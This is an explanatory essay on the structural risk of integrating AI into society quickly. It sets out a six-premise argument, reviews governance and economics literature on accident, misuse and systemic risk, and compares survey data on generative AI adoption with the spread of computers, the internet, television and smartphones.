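# The structural risk of integrating AI into society faster than earlier technologies

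## The argument and the terms it uses

Structural risk is the risk of harm from the way a technology changes the incentives and conditions under which everyone acts. Two more familiar kinds are accident risk, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road, and misuse risk, in which people use a system unethically or maliciously, such as a fraudster who clones a voice. Structural risk can arise even when systems work as intended and nobody misuses them, so a safety test on a single product can miss it.

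Some people argue that artificial intelligence (AI) carries a large structural risk because economies, governments and daily life are coming to depend on it so quickly. On this view, a society that took fifty years to rebuild itself around AI would face fewer dangers than one that did it in ten, even if both used the same products.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

The argument compares AI with electricity, the steam engine and the computer, which economists call general-purpose technologies. Under the usual definition, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, such a technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Those inventions in turn encourage improvements to the original technology. For example, a cheap electric motor gives people a reason to invent the washing machine, and washing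 machine makers then give motor makers a reason to build better motors.

*AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the economics, states without qualification that AI has all three features. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, concludes more cautiously that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) appears to have them, based on early evidence. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) examines each feature in turn and calls the evidence "suggestive".

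On breadth, Baily and colleagues found the heaviest use in the information sector, where many programmers work. They also found companies experimenting in health care, finance and electricity supply, sometimes with disappointing results. Improvement is easier to measure. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and a $299 graphics chip of that year did about fifty times as many calculations per second as a $349 chip of 2007. They count ChatGPT among the further inventions. It let ordinary people converse with models that they could previously reach only by writing code or using a specialist website. Their other examples include programming assistants, chatbots for legal work and software that connects AI models to robots.

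Another such invention is the AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision. A chatbot answers one question at a time, whereas an agent asked to get an insurance claim paid can look up the patient's record, fill in the form, submit it and deal with the insurer's reply. This matters to the argument because an organisation that hands a whole stretch of work to an agent has more reason to rearrange its staff and systems.

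The argument also depends on who holds a copy of the model. Many companies run their models on their own servers and can switch them off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Its maker can stop offering it but cannot recall the copies already running on other people's machines.

### From release to entanglement

Talk of AI "spreading" runs together four situations that differ in how hard it is to go back. An imaginary hospital shows the difference.

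The first is release. A company puts a chatbot on the market, and at the hospital nothing has changed.

Then a few doctors and nurses try the chatbot for letters to patients, some of them on their own phones. This is adoption, which means that people or organisations have started to use a technology, however lightly. A survey would now count the hospital as a user of AI. If the chatbot vanished overnight, the letters would take longer to write, but little else would change. Surveys count a lot of this light use. In Gallup figures that Baily and colleagues cite, half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

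Next the hospital buys agents to make appointments, follow up on treatment plans and submit insurance claims, all of which specialised agents can already do. It reorganises its patient records so that the agents can read and write them, draws up nursing rosters from the software's forecasts, and stops replacing clerks who leave. It also changes its rules so that doctors sign off a summary instead of having to read the file. This is integration, which means rebuilding work, systems or rules around a technology. Each step may save money, and some may improve care. Removing the AI would now require a project with a budget and a timetable, but the hospital still knows how to do it.

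A few years later, nobody at the hospital can do the work without AI. The last clerks who could prepare a claim by hand have retired, and the younger doctors have never worked from raw notes. The insurers have rebuilt their systems to deal with the hospital's agents and have closed the office that took claims by telephone. Hiring and retraining would solve only part of the problem, because the insurers would have to change as well. This last state is entanglement, in which the technology cannot be removed without changes to the other systems that rely on it.

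The hospital can become entangled without anyone deciding on it or noticing. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on firms that replace staff with AI, distinguishes a firm's visible output from its hidden dependence on human review, training and institutional competence. The hospital's claims may go out on time every month while the last people who understand them are leaving.

Outsiders have trouble telling the stages apart too. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models when a firm should invest in AI, warns against reading too much into adoption statistics. A firm running several small trials may be failing to commit, or it may be building skills that will outlast the current models. A firm with a large deployment may be ahead of its rivals, or it may have committed too early to a design that can't use better models. The number of users therefore measures adoption,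 but it is weak evidence of integration and even weaker evidence of entanglement.

Reversibility declines from one stage to the next. It means how quickly, cheaply and completely an organisation can undo a deployment. The decline can be uneven within an organisation. For example, a hospital's billing office may be entangled with AI while its surgeons have hardly begun to use it.

### The six premises

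In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Some harms come from changed incentives and from dependence, with no faulty product and no bad user.
2. Society is integrating AI faster than it integrated earlier general-purpose technologies.
3. Integration creates shared risks that no single product has.
4. When integration outruns learning and adjustment, people discover the harms late.
5. By then, withdrawal is costly.
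6. So the pace and reversibility of deployment need attention beyond the approval of each product.

The sixth is the conclusion. It has its own number because a person can accept the other five and still reject it.

The hospital example illustrates the more abstract premises. For premise 1, suppose that a rival across town cuts its costs with AI agents. Insurers pay both hospitals the same rates, so the first hospital adopts agents too, whatever its doubts. Even if the software works as advertised and everyone behaves decently, the town ends up with nobody who can do a hospital's paperwork by hand. Neither hospital chose this outcome or could have prevented it alone.

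To illustrate premise 3, suppose that three hundred hospitals have bought AI agents under a dozen brand names, all running on the same underlying model. A fault in that model would affect every hospital at the same time. The usual remedy of sending patients to the next hospital would fail, because that hospital would have the same fault. Testing the software at one hospital would not reveal this danger, because it depends on how many other hospitals use the same model.

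Premise 4 compares the speed of integration with the speed of learning and adjustment. Learning here means finding out what a technology does to the people and organisations that use it, and adjustment means changing laws, training and staffing in response. If a loss of skill among doctors takes five years to show up in patients' health, and most hospitals integrate AI within three, the evidence arrives after the decisions it should have informed. Premise 5 concerns the difficulty of reversing those decisions. A hospital that could return to its old methods in a week would suffer only the harm done before the discovery, but an entangled hospital has to either live with the harm or go through a long and disruptive retreat.

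Premises 2 and 4 are easy to confuse because both concern the speed of AI's integration. Premise 2 compares that speed with the spread of electricity or the computer, while premise 4 compares it with society's capacity to learn and adjust. Even if AI spread no faster than the personal computer did, society could fail to keep up if AI's effects took longer to understand. AI could also spread much faster and do no special damage if learning sped up as well. Refuting premise 2 therefore weakens the argument but does not refute it.

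Premise 6 is also vague. "Attention" to pace and reversibility could mean deploying AI more slowly, or deploying it at full speed with a working way to reverse the deployment. The premise also doesn't specify whether to slow development or deployment. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of either, and limiting one doesn't necessarily limit the other. If development of new models were frozen, the hospital could still become entangled with an existing one, and limits on what hospitals may deploy would not slow development at the laboratories.

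### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

Few people assert all six premises in this form, but researchers in AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI, have developed most of the ideas behind them. Premise 1 comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which held that AI could harm society without an accident or obvious misuse. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) connects this idea to speed and examines how rapid integration can affect whole systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also describes risks that can arise from collective dynamics even if no single AI system behaves badly. For premise 3, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) lists the failures that can follow when critical infrastructure relies on a single central model.

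On premise 4, *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (2026) notes that findings about particular AI tools may be out of date before publication. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the resulting problem for policymakers an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) comes closest to combining premises 5 and 6 by proposing to evaluate AI infrastructure before dependence on it becomes hard to reverse.

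Economists have modelled a version of premises 4 to 6 mathematically. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns over time whether a new technology is harmful, and in which some sectors cannot switch back once they have adopted it. Under those assumptions, gradual adoption is best. They give chatbots in secondary schools as an example of a deployment that may prove irreversible. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a contained trial, and then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which is mainly about job losses, suggests phased rollouts in sectors such as finance, legal services and hospital administration.

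Some leaders of AI companies have made related points, mostly about AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he expects AI to change the economy "far faster than previous technologies have". He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he went on to call for slower gains in what models can do, so that safety work and public debate have time to keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

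Critics dispute particular premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject premise 2. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of both camps, reports that skeptics often doubt the premise because they consider deep economic integration the relevant measure and chatbot sign-ups a misleading substitute.

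In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans challenges premise 4. He argues that if regulators can learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption generally reveals them sooner. He adds that the case is stronger where adoption is reversible, so he also disagrees with premise 5 wherever withdrawal turns out to be easy.

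People oppose premise 6 for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience over drastic intervention, meaning the capacity to absorb failures and recover from them. Others object specifically to slowing development. Axios reports fears among American laboratories and policymakers that slowing down alone would hand China the lead. When Amodei made his call in September 2026, President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, as the newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

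## How structural risk differs from accident, misuse and systemic risk

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for a structural view of AI in 2019, most people who worked on its dangers sorted them into accidents and misuse. They objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, the person or system that directly caused it. Governments then focus on that step too, by writing ethical guidelines for engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing culpable individuals. The chain of causes is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

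Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to ask how AI changes the situations in which people make decisions. AI might make competition look winner-take-all, for example, or make a defensive move hard to tell from an aggressive one. They also wanted analysts to ask how existing pressures, such as rivalry between companies or armies, affect the way people build and use AI.

Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after a surprise attack. If AI let a rival track missiles and submarines that used to be safe, even a government that wanted only to defend itself would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. Any war that followed might involve no AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit nobody yet knows how plausible this is.

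### The one-agent test

People who think about misuse imagine removing a malicious person's motive or access, and people who think about accidents imagine a more patient, competent or careful engineer. In both cases, a change in one decision-maker would make the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations it wouldn't. They therefore ask whether the level of risk would stay about the same if one decision-maker behaved differently. If it would, the risk lies in the incentives and conditions that everyone faces.

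Structural risk has been compared to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the avalanche off. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) explain in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that many different people could set it off, so anyone who tried to prevent it by controlling them would have to stop every one.

The main historical example is the outbreak of the First World War, to which Europe's railways contributed, on a prominent interpretation. Moving an army by rail required interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that feared attack could not mobilise part of its army as a precaution and wait. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. If one general had been more cautious, his country would have risked fighting with half its army still at home, and its neighbours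 would have had the same timetables and fears. The risk of war would have stayed about the same, so on this interpretation it was structural.

Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. The dispute also affects the result of the test. A few monarchs and ministers made the final decisions in 1914, and if any one of them could have stopped the war by refusing to mobilise, a change in one agent would have made an enormous difference. The case is a good illustration of how a technology could raise the risk of war while working properly, but it is weak evidence that the railways did.

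Their other case is less open to historical dispute, but the test gives a less clear answer. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a plain accident. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

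A change in one agent would very probably have made a difference to this crash. One engineer who insisted on keeping the brake enabled might have saved the pedestrian's life. But the same pressures would still have acted on that engineer's colleagues and on engineers at rival companies, who had other safety margins to reduce. How much difference one agent could have made therefore depends on whether the question is about a single death or about how often such deaths happen. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worded their test in terms of the level of risk, so they can count the Uber case as partly structural.

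*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, extends the test from people to AI systems. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented "simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls". Under this definition, the Uber crash no longer counts as structural, because one safety control would have prevented it.

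The test matters because it points to different remedies. More or better engineers might have helped at Uber, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that reducing the risk also means changing the pressures, usually through regulation and legal liability that apply to every competitor. No authority can impose such rules on countries, and more careful engineers would not remove the pressure to match an adversary's weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

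### Three meanings of systemic risk

Writers on AI often use "systemic risk" to mean something close to structural risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the academic literature on systemic risk, using "structural risk", "existential risk" and "societal harm" as alternative search terms. It identified thirteen categories of risk in the 86 papers selected, including loss of control, warfare, pollution and harms to animals. Three narrower definitions are also in use, and they conflict.

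In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than just one of its parts. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, quotes Kaufman and Scott's definition, which treats most or all of the parts moving together as evidence of this risk. The subprime mortgage crisis of 2008 is an example. The danger comes from links inside the system, because one bank's losses weaken the banks that lent to it, and their losses weaken others.

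*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models.

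The law does take some account of widespread use. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* lets a model qualify as posing systemic risk through its reach in the market, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 110* includes disruptions of critical sectors among its examples of such risks. In practice, though, capability takes priority. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the EU's code of practice must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

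The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. These include labour market disruption and threats to human autonomy. The report notes that the EU uses the term differently. It covers all four risks on the EU's list of systemic risks, but classifies them as malicious use or malfunctions instead.

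Suppose a terrorist uses the newest model to help design a pathogen, and the outbreak kills thousands of people in one city. Under the EU's definition, this is a central example of systemic risk, because the danger comes from what the most advanced models can do. Bengio and colleagues would class it as malicious use, since it takes only one user. In the financial sense, it is systemic only if the outbreak brings down an entire system, such as the hospitals or the banks, through the links between its parts. The one-agent test points to misuse, because the outbreak would not have happened without this terrorist.

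The classification is reversed for the imaginary town whose hospitals no longer employ anyone who can prepare an insurance claim by hand. If the same thing happened across a country, Bengio and colleagues could call it systemic, and it would pass the one-agent test. But it fits the EU's definition poorly, because a capable model that was no longer among the most advanced could cause it.

Carey points to a related gap in the EU's AI Act. The Act treats systemic risk as a property of models and regulates the products built on them separately, mostly through predefined categories of high-risk use. A product outside those categories may escape meaningful oversight even if it causes society-wide harm. This matters for premise 1 because organisations become dependent on AI through the products they install and the staff they stop hiring, and inspecting the underlying model would reveal little of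 that dependence.

### Feedback loops

Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated the effect of AI on incentives and the effect of incentives on AI as separate questions. Kilian adds the case in which the two reinforce each other, and divides structural risks into three groups. "Antecedent structural causes" are pressures that come before the AI hazard, as when competition leads a company to release a model that it hasn't thoroughly tested. "Antecedent AI system causes" start with the technology, as when AI makes a biological weapon easier to design. In "deleterious feedback loops", each effect strengthens its own cause.

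Kilian's main example is the race to develop AI. Companies release systems sooner to stay ahead of competitors, and may take less care over safety. Governments that regard AI as a matter of national security invest more, which gives the companies further reason to hurry. Distrust between countries adds to this. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and China sped up its own chip-making in response. Kilian sees three forces behind all of these feedback loops (trust, power and incentives), which act on everyone from individuals to states.

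A feedback loop can also form without rivalry. Intelligence agencies collect far more data than their analysts can read, so they have good reason to let AI choose what deserves attention. If the agencies then feed the results back through the same systems, the range of questions they consider could narrow. Eventually it might be hard to tell whether the government or the software was setting the priorities.

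Kilian's framework is not yet a tested theory. Kilian argues from examples, some of them contested, such as the influence of social media algorithms on the Brexit referendum, and proposes studying the loops with simulations and scenario exercises. Speed has a larger role in this framework than in the 2019 account. Kilian argues that regulators and legislatures respond slowly compared with the pace of AI development, and that governments under pressure may bypass them and deploy risky systems too early. This is plausible, but the examples do not compare fast integration with slow integration, so they cannot show how much of the danger comes from speed.

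### Is the category empty, or an excuse?

Kilian concedes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. The AI researcher David Krueger goes further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He considers the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) to be structural, and compares it to climate change. Accidents and misuse can have structural causes too. Engineers may be careless partly because they work to deadlines, and terrorists can use dangerous tools partly because somebody had a reason to publish them. If nearly every harm has structural causes, we learn very little about a harm by calling it structural, which makes it hard to treat structural risk as a distinct kind.

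Krueger objects to having to choose between "accident" and "misuse". When a company deploys a dangerous system and disaster follows, Krueger argues, calling it an "accident" absolves people who should have known better, and calling it "misuse" wrongly suggests that they wanted the disaster. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

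Rohin Shah, the DeepMind researcher who later became first author of the 2025 paper, replied that the words tend to have the opposite connotations when people discuss the deployment of a technology. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, noted that the presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

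Krueger granted that Shah had a good point about rhetoric, but still thought "structural" was often the better description. Without that term, people may conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Part of this dispute is only about the connotations of words, and the law already has more precise terms. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post recommended the legal scale that runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to accident. The decision by Uber's engineers to switch off the brake would point to recklessness if they knew it might kill someone, or negligence if they didn't know but should have. In either case, competition could still have pushed them towards the decision.

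Structural explanations of failure could also give companies an excuse, whatever terms are used. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) warns that AI developers may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice" but through organisational dynamics that preceded earlier technological disasters. A company's lawyers could cite that argument in its defence, since it implies that a company can complete every safety process and still drift.

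There is also a risk that everyone leaves structural problems to someone else. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their paper because these often require new norms or institutions and are much harder for an AI developer to address. However, they call for common standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety, and they expect some of their technical work to help regulators. This scope is reasonable for a technical paper. But Google DeepMind is one of the competitors whose rivalry creates the pressure to compromise on safety, and if every competitor left structural risks to others, none of them would work on those risks.

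Even so, a structural explanation need not excuse anyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the Uber crash gives investigators reason to question more people, including the executives whose decisions put pressure on the self-driving unit and the regulators who lacked the resources or competence to counteract that pressure. The account does not clear the engineers, because explaining why they took a risk does not show that they had no choice.

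### A way of looking at a harm

Clarke and Whittlestone answer the charge that the concept is empty by no longer treating structural risks as a separate class. They use "structural" for a perspective, which means looking at any kind of harm and asking how incentives made even competent and well-meaning people more likely to cause it. The Uber crash can then be an accident with structural causes, and so can a flood of AI-written misinformation be misuse with structural causes, if researchers released the model because publishing would help their careers or because journals rewarded it.

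This is a good reply, but if "structural" names a way of looking at risk, nobody can say what share of AI risk is structural, and Krueger's "large majority" has no literal meaning. A government also can't sensibly divide its budget between structural risk and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how important incentives are as a cause of a particular risk, and how much changing those incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. They add that one could still reserve the term for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that the boundary would be vague.

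Clarke later became more sceptical, and wrote in a comment that sorting risks this way mostly adds confusing abstraction. Things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and it's unclear what it would mean for a harm to be "mostly" due to one of them.

Premise 1 still holds after this concession, because it requires only that some harms arise without a faulty product or a bad user. Climate change, which Clarke and Whittlestone also mention, is a convincing example. Fossil fuels did what their buyers wanted, and few buyers meant harm. Possible examples for AI include monopolies, if the technology favours large companies, and the erosion of privacy as surveillance becomes more worthwhile. Another is gradual disempowerment, in which companies and armies hand over control to AI systems step by step because they could not otherwise compete. For AI, the premise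 still rests mainly on analogies and scenarios, and it does not specify how large the harms would be.

The 2019 account also gives little reason to think that rapid adoption makes such harms worse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the quick mobilisation that the railway timetables demanded and the machine speed of autonomous weapons, but both concern how fast people or machines must act once a technology is in place. In their avalanche analogy, the danger depends on how steep the slope is, however quickly it became steep. Carey cites a 2003 OECD report that had already named the pace of technological change as one of three contributors to systemic risk from technology. In the argument about AI, premises 2 to 5 have to connect pace with risk. That connection needs some care, because European countries had been building railways for more than eighty years by 1914, and if the timetables did help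 to cause the war, slow adoption had not prevented it.

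## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

AI gained more than 1.2 billion users in under three years, making it the "fastest-adopted technology in human history", according to a Microsoft report quoted in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). But user counts favour recent technologies, because the world has far more people than when radio arrived and most of them already have an internet connection. A fair test of premise 2 compares the share of a population that used each technology after the same number of years. The most careful comparison of that kind covers only the United States.

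### The American survey

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed about 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. They modelled their questions on the Current Population Survey, a government survey that first included questions about computers in 1984 and about the internet in 2001. The government had asked workers whether they used a computer for their job. Bick and colleagues asked the same question about generative AI, then asked about use outside work. They counted anyone who said yes to either question as a user, even if that person hadn't used generative AI in the past week.

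The comparison also needs a starting date for each technology. Bick and colleagues chose the first mass-market product, and settled on the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They dated the computer from the IBM PC in 1981, the internet from 1995, when the US government let it carry commercial traffic, and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Counting from those dates, about 20 per cent of Americans used a computer after three years and the internet after two. Bick, Blandin and Deming originally estimated that 39 per cent used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. They have since revised their early figures upwards, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* now gives 45 per cent for the third quarter of 2024, 55 per cent for a year later and 62 per cent for spring 2026.

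People who answer online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, which would inflate these numbers. To check, Bick and colleagues compared their results with a survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. In that survey, 27 per cent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, compared with 29 per cent in their own survey later that year. Using an online sample therefore does not seem to have inflated the numbers much.

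Most of this use is light. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks several surveys, also puts the share of working-age Americans who use AI at 62 per cent for May 2026. Nearly 90 per cent of them use AI every week, but only a quarter, or about 15 per cent of all working-age Americans, use it every day.

Other surveys produce different totals because their questions differ. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, and 24 per cent used them daily. Pew's sample includes retired people, and its question excludes other kinds of generative AI. A technology trade association reported in November that 75 per cent of American adults have used generative AI and 30 per cent use it every day (Wham, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have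 Used Generative AI*, 2026). "Have used" is the loosest test of the three because it includes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up.

### Two figures for one country

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that generative AI reached 53 per cent "population-level adoption" within three years. A note under the chart traces the number to the survey by Bick and colleagues, so it describes Americans aged 18 to 64, although people often repeat it as a global figure. The report's summary also ranks the United States 24th in the world, at 28.3 per cent. Both numbers are estimates for the United States, but a reader could mistake the 53 per cent for a world average and conclude that America lags far behind it. Worldwide, Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts adoption at 16.3 per cent of working-age people in late 2025 and 17.8 per cent in early 2026.

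The 28.3 per cent comes from Microsoft (2026), which uses activity logs from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share them, rather than a survey. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They take the share of Windows users who visit AI tools, adjust it for the share of people who have a desktop computer or tablet, and then scale the result up to include phones. For the last step, they assume that people split their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as the rest of their internet use.

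The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. In a hypothetical country where 15 per cent of people use AI on a computer and internet traffic divides equally between computers and phones, Misra and colleagues would estimate that the share using AI on a phone is also 15 per cent. They would add the two shares and subtract 2.25 points for people who do both (15 per cent of 15 per cent), which gives about 28 per cent. If AI use were twice as common on phones as on computers, the same calculation would give 15 plus 30 minus 4.5, or about 40 per cent. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about phones are difficult to validate.

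The method also misses some users. It tracks 19 AI tools, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), so someone who uses AI only inside another program may not be counted. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity a month. The survey also undercounts users when people don't realise they are using AI, for example when they read an AI-written summary above their search results.

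The survey probably gives a more accurate estimate than Microsoft of how many Americans use AI at all. Pew's figure of 49 per cent, from a separate sample, is much closer to the survey's than to Microsoft's, even though Pew included people over 65, who use AI less. Microsoft's method is more useful for comparing countries because it is the same for all of them.

### Moving the starting dates

Any ranking of technologies by how fast they spread depends on the start date chosen for each. Personal computers could be dated from 1977, when three popular home computers went on sale, or from 1981, when the IBM PC did. Similarly, language models existed before ChatGPT. The ranking would mean little if it changed with every reasonable choice of date.

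An earlier start date for the computer makes its spread look slower, since it would then have taken seven years to reach 20 per cent of Americans. A later start date doesn't make its spread look fast, because use rose steadily from 20 per cent in 1984 to 70 per cent in 2003 and took many years to reach half.

The internet comes closer to matching generative AI's speed of adoption. *Internet users for the United States*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, has a figure for every year since 1990. In 1995, the usual starting date, 9 per cent of Americans were already online, which gives the internet a head start. To match generative AI, the internet would have to reach about 55 per cent in three years. It passed that level between 2001 and 2002, so the three years would have to start in late 1998 or 1999. That is too late to count as the beginning, because about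 a third of Americans were already using the internet by then.

The comparison also depends on the start date chosen for AI. The table keeps the internet's start date at 1995 and tries earlier start dates for AI. Each row shows the internet's share after the same number of years, for comparison with the 55 per cent that generative AI had reached by the third quarter of 2025.

| AI's starting date | Years until 2025 | Internet's share after the same time | Which is ahead |
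|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, ChatGPT | 3 | 30% | AI |
| 2020, GPT-3 | 5 | 43% | AI |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 6 | 49% | AI |
| 2018, the first GPT | 7 | 59% | Internet |
| 2017, the transformer design behind these models | 8 | 62% | Internet |

AI adoption remains ahead of internet adoption if AI's start is dated later than 2018. With a 2018 start, the spring 2026 figure of 62 per cent puts the two level. The two series cover slightly different groups because the internet figures include people of all ages, but Bick and colleagues found that the internet figures closely match the government's figures for working-age adults in the years when both exist.

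Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* considers the same objection and accepts GPT-3 as a possible starting date, but rejects anything much earlier because the models were much less useful. Anyone who dates AI from a research paper should also date the internet from the research network of 1969, which would mean the internet took more than thirty years to reach half of Americans. On any consistent choice of dates, Americans took up generative AI faster than they took up the internet.

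### Radio, television, smartphones and apps

AI could be spreading faster than computers and the internet, which were both rather slow, without spreading faster than every previous technology. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 per cent of American households, and the telephone about six, according to Epoch AI. Radio was quicker, reaching about 40 per cent of homes by the 1930 census, ten years after regular commercial broadcasting began.

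Television is the most serious challenge to the claim that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. The Early Television Museum's *Estimated U.S. TV Sets and Stations* lists the share of American homes with a set at the end of each year after the Second World War. Pew Research Center's *Smartphone Adoption and Usage* reports that 35 per cent of adults owned a smartphone in May 2011, and its *Smartphone Ownership 2013* reports that 56 per cent owned one two years later.

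| Technology | Who or what was counted | Clock starts | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Adults aged 18 to 64 | 2022, ChatGPT | 55% after 3 years |
| Smartphone | Adults | 2007, iPhone | 35% after 4 years, 56% after 6 |
| Television | Homes | End of 1946 | 9% after 3 years, 53% after 6 |
| Internet | People of all ages | 1995, commercial traffic | 30% after 3 years, 49% after 6 |
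| Computer | Adults aged 18 to 64 | 1981, IBM PC | 20% after 3 years |

Generative AI leads the table, but television's position owes a lot to its slow first years, when few sets and stations existed. Television went from 9 per cent of homes at the end of 1949 to 53 per cent at the end of 1952. Generative AI covered the same range in less than three years, so on this measure it is only slightly faster. The comparison is inexact because one television served a whole family, which makes adoption look higher in a count of homes than it would in a count of people. But a family had to buy an expensive set to be counted, while a ChatGPT user only has to type a question.

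AI's lead also comes almost entirely from its first two years. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, its share rose from 45 to 62 per cent, or about ten points a year. Smartphones gained 21 points in the two years to 2013, and television gained 28 in the two years to the end of 1952. A rise of ten points a year is fast for a technology that has already reached about a third of the population, but it has happened before.

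Social media also spread slowly at first, but individual apps have spread extremely quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Epoch AI names two apps that may have grown even faster, the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads. When a product builds on an existing one, as Threads did by letting people join with their Instagram accounts, rapid sign-ups can be a poor measure of its effect on society.

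Generative AI had a similar advantage. In The Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming calls computers and the internet "base layers" that made the new technology easy to adopt. The first PC buyers paid for expensive hardware, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. AI did spread quickly, and this explains much of its speed. But it also makes fast adoption weaker evidence of deep commitment, because people who spent nothing on a technology lose no money by dropping it.

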